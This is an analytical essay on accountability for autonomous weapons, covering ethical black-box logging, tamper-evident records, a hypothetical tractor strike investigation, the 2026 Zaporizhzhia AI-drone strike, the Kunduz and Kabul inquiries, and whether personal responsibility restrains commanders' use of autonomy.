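In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to discover how and why a robot caused an accident.

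IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can use to grade an autonomous system. The levels start at 0, for no transparency, and are set separately for five groups, which include users, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A munition with a clear display but no stored data could therefore score well for users and badly for investigators.

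Neither proposal is specific to weapons. For the battalion's loitering munitions, a useful record would contain at least the following.

| Record | Detail needed | Use in the tractor case |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The exact model and settings loaded at launch | Shows whether the munition flew with the version the lawyers approved |
| Sensor inputs | Images as the software received them, before compression | Lets engineers rerun the decision |
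| Target nominations | Every object marked, with the confidence score, including those just below the threshold | Shows whether the tractor was an isolated error |
| Limits | Target types, area, duration, number of attacks and response to a lost link, with the name of whoever set each | Separates the commander's choices from the manufacturer's defaults |
| Human actions | What each person saw, opened, approved or cancelled, with times | Shows whether anyone could have stopped the strike |
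| Communications | Delays, losses and undelivered commands, recorded at both ends | Separates an operator who did nothing from one whose command never arrived |
| Later changes | Updates, repairs and altered files after the attack | Prevents a quick fix from erasing the fault |

The recorded times are useful only if the clocks agree. If the clock on the operator's console is three seconds behind the munition's, a cancellation sent two seconds after the strike will appear to have been sent one second before it. Each device should therefore record how far its clock had drifted when it last synchronised.

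Military rules are less specific than this table. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which its directive applies to autonomous weapons, call for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI with similar wording, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These commitments mainly concern how engineers build a system. An army could document its training data perfectly and still have no record of what a munition's sensors detected before it struck. The Senate committee's draft comes closer because its record-keeping rule covers target selection.

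Civilian rules on record-keeping are firmer. The European Union's AI Act provides for automatic logging in high-risk systems and requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

When munitions coordinate with each other, the record also has to capture their collective behaviour. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* points out that no single drone's conduct reveals whether a swarm's operation respected the law. If munition 4 passes a target to munition 7, investigators need the message between them as well as both sets of images. They can trace the decision more easily when one lead drone coordinates the others, but losing that drone's log is then much more serious.

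### Custody, retention and tampering

The battalion needs its own copy of the records, because it may fly the same munitions again that night. A second copy should go automatically to an office outside its chain of command, such as an inspector general or a military prosecutor, since the battalion's commander may be under investigation. The manufacturer can help interpret the files, but investigators should be able to read them without its permission.

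Storing mission video costs little. At 5 megabits per second, half an hour of video from one munition takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, so a mission with ten munitions produces about 11 gigabytes. A thousand such missions would fit on a single large hard drive. An army could reasonably keep everything for several years, and keep the file on any mission with a report of civilian harm until all proceedings end. Reports can arrive late, and the crimes in the Rome Statute have no time limit for prosecution. The army should also keep the software for as long as it keeps the logs, because a log is much less useful once nobody can run the version that produced it.

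Keeping footage for a long time can endanger the people it shows. Kuptel and Williams noted that autonomous systems collect a lot of data over populated areas, and that users have a duty to secure it. Footage of farmers going to work could help investigators identify who died in an attack, but an intelligence service could also use it to track people. Investigators' access should therefore be separate from general intelligence access.

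To detect tampering, engineers can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before:

**hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)**

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after entry n. If someone changes the confidence score in entry 40, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one change. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to the outside office. Numbering the entries, and adding one at fixed intervals even when nothing happens, makes it possible to detect whether the end of the log has been deleted. None of this proves that an entry was true when it was recorded. If a faulty sensor supplies the wrong position, the chain will preserve that error.

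A unit might turn the recorder off. The easiest protection is to build the munition so that it will not arm unless the recorder works, and to make disabling the recorder a disciplinary offence in itself. A missing log cannot prove a commander guilty of a war crime, but it can justify removing the commander's authority to use the weapon.

### What logs cannot show

The inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown had unusually good data for 1988. Tapes from the Aegis system showed that the Iranian airliner was climbing throughout its flight, while crew members had reported it descending towards them. The tapes did not show why trained sailors believed the opposite, so the investigators had to infer the effects of stress and expectation from interviews.

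Learned software creates a similar problem inside the machine. Engineers who have the exact model and the original image can usually reproduce a nomination. They can then alter the image, for example by removing the tractor's exhaust pipe or its shadow, and see whether the score drops. This shows which features affect the result, though several may matter only in combination, and it does not provide the kind of reason a soldier could give.

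Heat maps that highlight the supposedly important parts of an image need particular caution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced similar maps. Such a map can look like an explanation but reveal little about what the model learned. Investigators can usually learn more from the model's error rates on a few hundred images of local tractors than from a heat map of one image.

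Records of human approval have limits too. If an operator approves a strike 0.9 seconds after the image appears, the operator cannot have reviewed it for eight seconds. But an interval of twelve seconds proves only that the operator had time to look, since he or she may have been talking on the radio. Records of when officers opened and signed each case would narrow the dispute over Lavender, but would not settle how carefully they examined it. Asking operators to enter what they see before the software reveals its label gives better evidence, because investigators can compare that judgment with the image.

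Authority is also hard to establish from a log. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent was authorised to act, but not who bears legal responsibility or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Its definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons. The paper proposes registering each system and tying it cryptographically to an identified legal person and to legal terms that software checks while the system acts. A battalion could get some of the benefit by recording the order number and the issuing officer beside each login. Investigators would then know more easily whom to question, but a court would still have to decide whether the officer did anything wrong.

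### Destroyed munitions and secret files

A loitering munition usually destroys itself in a successful strike. Aircraft recorders are built to survive a crash, but armouring a recorder inside a small drone would leave less weight for the battery or the warhead. The drone can instead send out the essential record before the strike: one image, the score, the position, the time and the software version.

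Suppose this record takes up 50 kilobytes. Over a link that carries 100 kilobits per second, transmission takes four seconds. If ten munitions nominate targets at once and share the link, the last record arrives after 40 seconds, which is too late if each munition attacks 20 seconds after nominating its target. Releasing them in pairs would help the investigator as well as the operator. A commander could also forbid any strike over farmland until the console confirms that it has received the record. This would leave the munitions no more vulnerable to jamming than a ban on strikes when the link fails.

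If no data arrived from the munition, other evidence may survive. Nearby munitions may have filmed the explosion, and residents may have recorded it on phones or security cameras. Investigators can examine the same software on unused munitions, and may be able to recover some that failed to detonate. Fragments can identify the weapon, and the crater can indicate the direction it came from.

Secrecy can keep surviving records from anyone outside the armed forces. Governments have a legitimate reason to hide the images that confuse their weapons, but this doesn't justify hiding everything. Investigators and judges with security clearance can examine the full file, while a victim's family receives the time and cause of the attack, the findings about responsibility and the response. A defence ministry can also publish a log's digital fingerprint soon after an attack without revealing the log's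 contents. A court that obtains the log years later can then check whether anyone has changed it since the fingerprint was published.

### Investigating the tractor strike

Suppose the operator in the invented case reports that munition 7 has hit a tractor. The commander stops the remaining attacks and calls in investigators from outside the battalion. Guidelines that the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published in 2019 emphasise securing evidence at the scene and investigating promptly and impartially.

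The investigators' most urgent job is to preserve evidence. They copy the console, isolate the unused munitions so that no update overwrites their software, and obtain the patrol's radio log and the test report. They photograph the site and collect fragments. They interview the operator before he or she sees the logs, because people tend to adjust their memories to fit a timeline. The witnesses may include the driver's relatives and neighbours, who know when the fields are normally busy.

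They then put the records from every device on one clock.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:11:40 | Munition 7 | Nominates a troop carrier with confidence 0.86; the threshold is 0.80 and the attack will follow in 20 seconds |
| 14:11:42 | Console | Displays the nomination in the queue |
| 14:11:46 | Console | Operator opens an earlier nomination from munition 3 |
| 14:11:54 | Console | Operator opens the image from munition 7 |
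| 14:11:57 | Link | Contact with munition 7 is lost |
| 14:11:59 | Console | Operator presses "cancel" |
| 14:12:00 | Munition 3 | Camera films an explosion at the tractor's position |

The operator recognised the tractor and pressed the button within five seconds of opening the image, but someone who had only the record from munition 7 might conclude that the operator ignored the tractor for 20 seconds. Even if the link had not been lost, a cancellation that took two seconds to arrive, as the image had, would have reached the munition at 14:12:01, a second too late. The 12 seconds that the nomination spent in the queue mattered more than the lost link, and that delay resulted from giving one operator ten munitions.

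Investigators next need to classify the failure. Kuptel and Williams define malfunction as action inconsistent with a system's intended functioning, and misuse as intentional use for something the system was not designed to do. A mistaken identification doesn't fit clearly into either category. Every such error could be called a malfunction, because nobody intended the munition to strike tractors. But if the army accepts a weapon that misidentifies 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, the weapon is performing to specification when it makes one of those errors. Investigators should count only departures from specification as malfunctions, because otherwise a commander could dismiss a known error rate as bad luck.

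On that approach, the attack would be a malfunction if munition 7 had attacked outside its 4 square kilometres or with a score below 0.80, but the log shows neither. It would be misuse if the legal approval excluded areas with farm machinery and the commander knew this. If the approval had no such condition, the investigators must ask whether the error was foreseeable. They run the same software on 500 images of tractors from the district, and it labels 40 of them, or 8 per cent, as armour. Anyone could have run that test before the mission. The finding therefore implicates, to different degrees, the testers who tested only in the desert, the officials who accepted their report and the commander who did not ask about farm traffic.

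The responses don't all need the same proof, and they shouldn't wait for each other:

- A technical response can begin the same day. The army can suspend that software version over farmland, tell every other unit that uses it, and cut the number of munitions per operator.
- Compensation can follow once investigators know who died and which weapon did it.
- Discipline requires a breach of a duty, such as accepting the manufacturer's setting for a lost link without considering it.
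- Prosecution requires evidence that someone had the state of mind the relevant war crime demands. A message in which the commander accepted that tractors would probably be hit would matter far more than the tractor's confidence score.

Learning from a harmful attack can conflict with punishing those responsible. Under international civil aviation rules, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. Engineers and operators speak more freely under such rules. An army could copy this by having a safety team investigate the software while a separate legal team decides about charges, with both using the same preserved logs. The safety team should not hand over confidential interviews, but it should not be able to withhold the logs from the prosecutor.

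### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). On the day of the attack, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine injured. The New York Times investigated the attack and published its account in August.

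Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, reports that the technical evidence came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft resembling a model plane, and it flew in a group of about six. None of them transmitted radio signals. They carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but had no antennas for contact with an operator. One minicomputer was unencrypted, so the experts could view the stored terrain images used for navigation, and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

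Investigators concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose the final target by itself. The software had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached one because it failed to clear a building near the station.

Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its product, but this shows only what hardware the drones contained. The reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two drones that had carried such modules. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people, so the conclusion about that drone depends partly on Ukrainian officials and partly on its similarity to the other two. Radio silence does not prove that nobody was steering it, because some Russian drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable. But a cable would normally leave a spool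 or fibre in the wreckage, and it would not explain the target-recognition code. Taken together, the evidence strongly suggests that nobody was steering the drone at the end.

The description "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) is more debatable. The drone fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon if its target was the propane tank, because the software selected the tank. But if the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit. The deaths may not have resulted from either choice, since the drone seems to have killed the three people because it flew badly. The reports do not establish whether it had already picked a tank.

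In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses the strike to argue that laws based on individual intent no longer fit. He questions who intended the deaths, since the operators chose a type of target and not a victim. He thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if their weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it, and that after a jammed flight nobody can verify what the drone detected.

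His concern about unobserved flights is reasonable, but the Zaporizhzhia wreckage shows that verification is sometimes possible. Drones that failed to explode still held their maps and target categories, though these files show what a drone was prepared to attack, not necessarily what its sensors detected in its last seconds. The argument about intent is less convincing here. If the petrol station was a civilian object and the people who sent the drone knew it, directing the attack at the station can itself be a war crime, whether or not they wanted anyone to die and even if the software chose which tank to hit.

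The station could have been a lawful target if, for example, it was supplying military vehicles, and prosecutors would then have to examine whether the attack was proportionate. The wider pattern makes a military reason specific to this station less likely. bne IntelliNews' *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* (2026) reports about three attacks a day, citing CNN, Ukrainian officials and at least 30 verified videos, and describes the campaign as aimed at civilian fuel supplies. The scale of the campaign suggests that senior officers chose or approved petrol stations as a category of target.

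There is a precedent for pursuing such people. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, and then for the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The alleged crimes include directing attacks at civilian objects. Prosecutors could build a similar case over strikes on petrol stations from orders, intercepted messages and the pattern of repeated strikes, with the drone's target list as supporting evidence. Ukrainian investigators already combine such sources. *Killzone* (2025), Truth Hounds' study of Russian drone attacks along the Dnipro, distinguishes signs of deliberate damage from signs that an operator lost control, and uses eyewitness testimony and Russian Telegram channels to look for evidence of intent.

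The operator who entered the route could also be liable if he or she knew the station was civilian. Developers could be liable if they trained the software on propane tanks in order to help attack civilian stations. The case against Nvidia is much weaker, because a general-purpose component is far removed from the decision to attack. Nvidia also denies selling the modules in Russia and says it cannot track devices that pass through resellers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new liability for companies that build these systems, which would make more sense for the targeting software's developers than for the chipmaker.

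If the attack was unlawful, Russia is the party most clearly responsible. The drone's design is also hard to defend by Russia's own diplomatic standard. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* says Russia's position in Geneva relies on "timely intervention and deactivation" to satisfy accountability, and a drone without a communications link allows neither after launch.

Kuptel and Williams predicted in 2014 that the main difficulty would usually be finding an effective judicial remedy, not attributing responsibility to the state. The Zaporizhzhia families are in roughly that position. They can submit claims to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the register only records claims and does not pay them.

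### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes show what investigations can achieve when people made every targeting decision and the armed forces had access to the records and witnesses.

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The intended target was a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had occupied. The military's inquiry, released in April 2016, found several failures. The crew had taken off early without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. The aircraft's communications failed in flight, so it could not send video to headquarters. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a possible missile, its targeting system pointed to an empty field, so the crew looked for the nearest building that fitted a verbal description of the target and found the hospital.

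Headquarters had a chance to catch the mistake. The gunship's crew sent it the target's coordinates about a minute before firing, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. The attack began at 2.08 a.m., and MSF reached an American officer by telephone at 2.20. Commanders did not realise what had happened until 2.37, after the gunship had stopped firing, even though people controlled the weapon and had plenty of time to intervene.

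The inquiry concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary measures such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining, but none faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Human Rights Watch objected that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. The same dispute would arise over a munition's foreseeable errors. The United States made condolence payments and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. MSF asked for an independent international investigation but did not get one.

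There was even less individual accountability for the Kabul strike. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a drone killed ten civilians, including seven children. Operators had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing a bomb. He worked for an American aid organisation and had been carrying water containers.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and called it an honest mistake. He found execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but Said considered the child easy to miss in real time. He recommended ways to challenge a team's assumptions before a strike and left discipline to commanders. In December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted the commanders'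 recommendation to punish nobody. The government promised payments to the family.

Investigators in both inquiries could reconstruct events in far more detail than anyone has managed for Zaporizhzhia, but neither inquiry led to a prosecution. Better logs from autonomous weapons would not resolve the dispute about recklessness or remove a commander's discretion over discipline. A military can also misread its own records. The American military had the Kabul video from the start, yet its most senior officer initially called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published its own reconstruction, based on security-camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace and interviews with his colleagues and family.

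## Testing whether responsibility restrains autonomy

Responsibility can be the "natural limit" that Kuptel and Williams predicted only if commanders who expect to answer for a machine refuse to release one that nobody can predict. This depends on someone detecting any harm the machine causes, investigators tracing it to the commander's decision, and superiors or a court imposing a sanction that the commander cares about. The commander must also be free to refuse.

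Armed forces hold back from using the most autonomous weapons, at least for some purposes. The evidence suggests that ministry rules and doubts about performance explain this more than commanders' fear of being held accountable does.

### How the expected sanction shrinks

A simple formula shows how the restraint could fail:

**expected sanction = chance of wrongful harm × chance of attribution × severity**

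Attribution here covers every step between the harm and the sanction. Suppose a commander can choose between an unpredictable munition, which has a 10 per cent chance of causing wrongful harm on a mission, and a predictable one, which has a 1 per cent chance. The sanction is dismissal, and the commander would lose ten years of a career, or 3,650 days. The table shows the expected loss per mission.

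| Choice | Attribution at 20% | Attribution at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable munition | 73 days | 3.7 days |
| Predictable munition | 7.3 days | 0.4 days |
| Difference | 66 days | 3.3 days |

At either attribution rate, the predictable munition is ten times safer for the commander's career. But the commander weighs the difference in days against everything else, and that difference falls from 66 days when attribution is at 20 per cent to about three when it is at 1 per cent. If the unpredictable munition hits more targets, and the commander values the resulting praise at 20 days of career, he or she will choose the predictable munition only when attribution is above about 6 per cent.

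Harsher punishment can't easily make up for this. To restore the original deterrent, the sanction would have to be 20 times as severe, equivalent to the loss of 200 years of a career. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

The share of wrongful strikes for which a commander is punished can fall from 20 to 1 per cent without anything extraordinary happening. If observers detect 80 per cent of wrongful strikes, investigators trace half of those to a commander and superiors punish half of those commanders, the share is 20 per cent. If the strikes happen behind enemy lines, and observers detect only 20 per cent and investigators trace a tenth of those, the share is 1 per cent, even though superiors are as strict as before. Good evidence does not guarantee punishment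 either, since the American armed forces punished nobody for the Kabul strike.

The more serious problem is that the features that make a weapon unpredictable also tend to hide what it did. A supervised munition might have a 5 per cent chance of causing wrongful harm and a 20 per cent chance of attribution, while for an unlinked one the figures might be 10 per cent and 1 per cent. The unlinked munition would be twice as likely to cause wrongful harm but carry a tenth of the expected sanction, so a commander concerned only with their career would have a reason to prefer it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a related point about the UN expert group's latest report: once jamming cuts a drone off, only what people did before launch remains relevant to liability.

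Routine use restores some of the restraint. Over 100 independent missions with the unpredictable munition, the chance of at least one sanction is about 87 per cent at the higher attribution rate and 10 per cent at the lower one. But commanders change posts every few years, and many would leave before the risk had built up.

### What officers are willing to use

If responsibility restrains commanders, officers should be less willing to use a weapon as its autonomy increases. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees said whether they would deploy on a combat mission alongside four kinds of potentially lethal robot.

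Only 3.3 per cent of these future officers were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a human operator controlled every function, and about 6 per cent when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions under human control. Support dropped sharply when the robot could decide how to use force in predefined areas without direct oversight, though 51.7 per cent were still willing or somewhat willing. This is close to the arrangement in the tractor case, so roughly half would have accepted it.

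The last robot could set its own tasks in any environment and learn from its mistakes. The share of trainees who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy alongside it was 41.9 per cent in the navy, 48.2 per cent in the army and 50 per cent in the air force. The average, weighted by the number of trainees from each service, is about 47 per cent. These figures do not support Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion that a significant majority would be unwilling. Counting the undecided might produce a majority, but those trainees did not say they were unwilling.

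Fewer respondents rated accountability problems as an important risk (59.4 per cent) than loss of human control (75.5 per cent), safety (83 per cent) or accuracy (more than 86 per cent). An officer may care about accuracy because he or she will have to answer for mistakes, but the survey doesn't distinguish that motive from wanting equipment that works. Nearly all the respondents were between 18 and 24, and the question was about serving beside a robot rather than ordering its release.

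The American war-college officers in Lushenko's survey are much closer to such decisions. They read descriptions of a large war in which the army used a new AI technology, whose features and results were randomly varied, and rated their trust in it. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which seems to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings, and cautions that the officers do not represent the American military as a whole.

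Officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control. These preferences fit the natural-limit argument, but average trust was above the midpoint even for the least precise systems.

International regulation also increased trust. Lushenko had suggested beforehand that officers might favour such oversight partly because it spreads accountability for civilian deaths. If so, the result supports the idea that personal accountability holds officers back, but also implies that sharing accountability would make them more willing to use the technology. The experiment did not test that explanation, and officers may just think regulated systems are safer.

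Most civilians will never have to answer for a strike, so surveys of the public can help test whether responsibility is what makes officers reluctant. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Because civilians share officers' reluctance without bearing their responsibility, that reluctance is weak evidence that responsibility restrains officers. The questions put to the two groups differed too much to show whether officers are more cautious than civilians.

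### The test near Bakhmut

The most direct evidence about fully autonomous weapons comes from a Ukrainian test in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, described it to *New Scientist* at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, set to attack whatever they found. The drones had no video link or other connection to an operator. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. People then flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

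UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. So the account comes from one person, who makes drones for a living and wants the rules to change.

Ukraine reportedly did not repeat the test, but officials have given no public reason, so this is not clear evidence of restraint. One possible reason is that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stage, though it is unclear whether those rules already applied in 2024. The results may also have been disappointing, since ten drones hit about three targets. One academic interviewed by *New Scientist* inferred that the test must have shown that keeping people involved was more effective. Stray drones could also have endangered Ukrainian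 soldiers.

None of these explanations depends on a commander fearing punishment, and Kokhanovskyy's openness about the test makes it unlikely that the people involved expected to be punished. The choice of location fits the natural-limit argument somewhat better. Years of fighting had driven most civilians out of the area, so a commander could reasonably expect the drones to find mostly military targets. The absence of most civilians would not protect a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender, because the drones attacked whatever they detected.

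The prohibition may not last either. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. Once such a system is in service, removing that step might take little more than a software change and a new order.

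### The spread of autonomous targeting

Outside Ukraine, most armed forces still use autonomous weapons cautiously. The ICRC reports that these weapons typically attack missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Landmines are the main exception. This pattern is the best evidence for a natural limit on autonomy, because commanders accept the most autonomy where a mistake is least likely to kill a civilian. But it also has a technical explanation, since a missile over the sea is easier to recognise than a troop carrier beside a barn. The ICRC sees a recent trend towards looser limits on where forces use these weapons and against which targets.

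The trend is clearest in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reports that both sides increasingly use drones that find, follow and destroy targets by themselves, although Ukrainian soldiers say people still decide whether to attack. Some of this growth poses little risk to civilians. For example, AI-assisted interceptors account for nearly 30 per cent of the aerial targets Ukraine destroys, according to UNITED24 Media. A commander who worries about wrongful harm could still use more autonomy against incoming drones.

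Responsibility does not restrain Russia's use of autonomous weapons in cities. The July strike in Zaporizhzhia does not seem to be an isolated case, because Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators based their conclusions about AI targeting on wreckage from several attacks. However good the forensic work is, a Russian commander has little reason to expect punishment at home for civilian deaths in a campaign that senior officers appear to have approved.

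McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions completely. Jamming is the strongest of these incentives because it defeats drones that need human approval. Ukraine has kept a rule against full autonomy despite this pressure, which is evidence that restraint is possible. But the ministry imposes this restraint, and the pressure to relax it grows as jamming defeats more drones.

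### Pressure from the top in Washington

The natural-limit argument relies on commanders to restrain autonomy, but in the United States political leaders are pressing them to move faster. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 called on the military and national security agencies to accelerate their use of AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It also told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

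IANS's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reports that the memorandum sets new rules on oversight, security and accountability as well as demanding speed. If those rules made wrongful strikes easier to trace, they could give commanders more reason for caution. Much military AI also has nothing to do with selecting targets, so faster adoption is not in itself evidence of greater autonomy in weapons.

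On 30 September, defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November calls for initial operations by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

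A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. The memo says that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The approved mission, to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones. Any new autonomous weapon would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09. But a force with many more drones will need many more operators unless it gives the drones more autonomy.

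A single headquarters could make attribution easier, because investigators would know which general was responsible for a weapon's development. But the same general would probably be judged on how quickly the armed forces adopted it. A battalion commander who received the weapon would be even less able to object. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but an order to use an approved munition that sometimes misidentifies tractors is unlikely to be manifestly unlawful. Lushenko notes that even senior officers may have no choice about adopting AI, though their rank gives them some influence over how the forces develop it, train with it and integrate it.

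Galliott and Wyatt expect a unit that does not trust a machine to ignore it, use it as little as possible or leave it behind, whatever the doctrine requires. This quiet refusal is probably the most realistic form of the natural limit. But it depends on how much the unit trusts the machine, and a unit may come to trust a munition that works well against armour long before anyone learns how it performs among farm vehicles.

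### The risk of refusing

Commanders also answer for the lives of their own soldiers. If a battalion commander keeps the munitions on the ground and enemy armour kills members of the battalion, superiors and families may ask why. The army will know that its own soldiers are dead, but it may never hear about a farmer killed by the munitions.

Suppose refusing adds 2 percentage points to the chance that such deaths occur, superiors blame the commander in 30 per cent of those cases, and a blamed commander loses five years of career. The expected loss from refusing is then about 11 days. That is well below the predictable munition's 66-day advantage when attribution is at 20 per cent, but more than three times its advantage at 1 per cent. A commander's responsibility for their own troops can therefore outweigh their responsibility for civilians when civilian deaths are hard to trace.

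Public opinion may add to this pressure. In a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz, which Galliott and Wyatt cite, Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 per cent when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. The Australian trainees had similar priorities. Between 83 and 89 per cent said reduced harm to their own forces, to allies and to civilians was an important benefit, far more than considered accountability an important risk.

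Commanders who refuse a weapon early are protected because it is hard to prove that the weapon would have saved anyone. Once neighbouring battalions use the same munitions every day and lose fewer soldiers, the comparison is easy, and a commander who still refuses has to explain why. The natural limit that responsibility places on autonomy would then weaken as adoption spreads, even if the munitions became no more predictable.

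Concern for troops does not always lead people to favour machines. Lushenko cites 2019 research by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. A commander who refuses autonomy can also usually still use the weapon. The battalion could have sent the same munitions and required the operator to approve each strike, which would have protected its soldiers almost as well if the targets were slow or parked.

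Responsibility may sometimes require more autonomy. Lushenko cites Hammes and Riesen, who argue that armed forces have a duty to use AI to reduce civilian casualties. If an autonomous munition would kill fewer civilians than artillery in a particular attack, the duty to take precautions favours the munition. A conscientious commander would then release it, so responsibility would restrain the use of artillery rather than autonomy.

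### Responsibility beyond compliance

So far the argument has treated responsibility as something that other people enforce. In the essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, the political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to a similarly narrow view. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. On her account, responsibility is a relation between people. Those who use force owe an answer to the people it affects and must regard them as human beings rather than data points.

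Schwarz thinks that work on "responsible AI" has largely lost sight of this. Researchers and officials ask how to build responsibility into a design or translate it into policy, and mostly end up asking whether a system complies with humanitarian law. Schwarz accepts that such work is important, but argues that an action can be lawful without being ethical, and wants people to ask instead whether what they are doing now will lead to a more violent future. Schwarz (2025) had already argued in *On the new demise of ethics* that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" as AI becomes part of the basic infrastructure of armed forces.

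This criticism matters for the natural limit because conscience does not depend on investigators. A commander who feels personally answerable to the people in the fields may refuse to release an unpredictable munition even if nobody could trace the harm. But autonomy can also weaken conscience. Filler warns that confidence scores and validation procedures can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own. A commander may also never learn whom a munition killed if it flies without a communications link.

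One reply to Schwarz is Kraska's argument that professional accountability already extends beyond legal compliance. The disciplinary measures after Kunduz show that superiors sometimes enforce it. Filler wants to build on this tradition of accountability by reasserting the responsibilities of human command, and agrees with Schwarz that legal compliance is no substitute for judgment.

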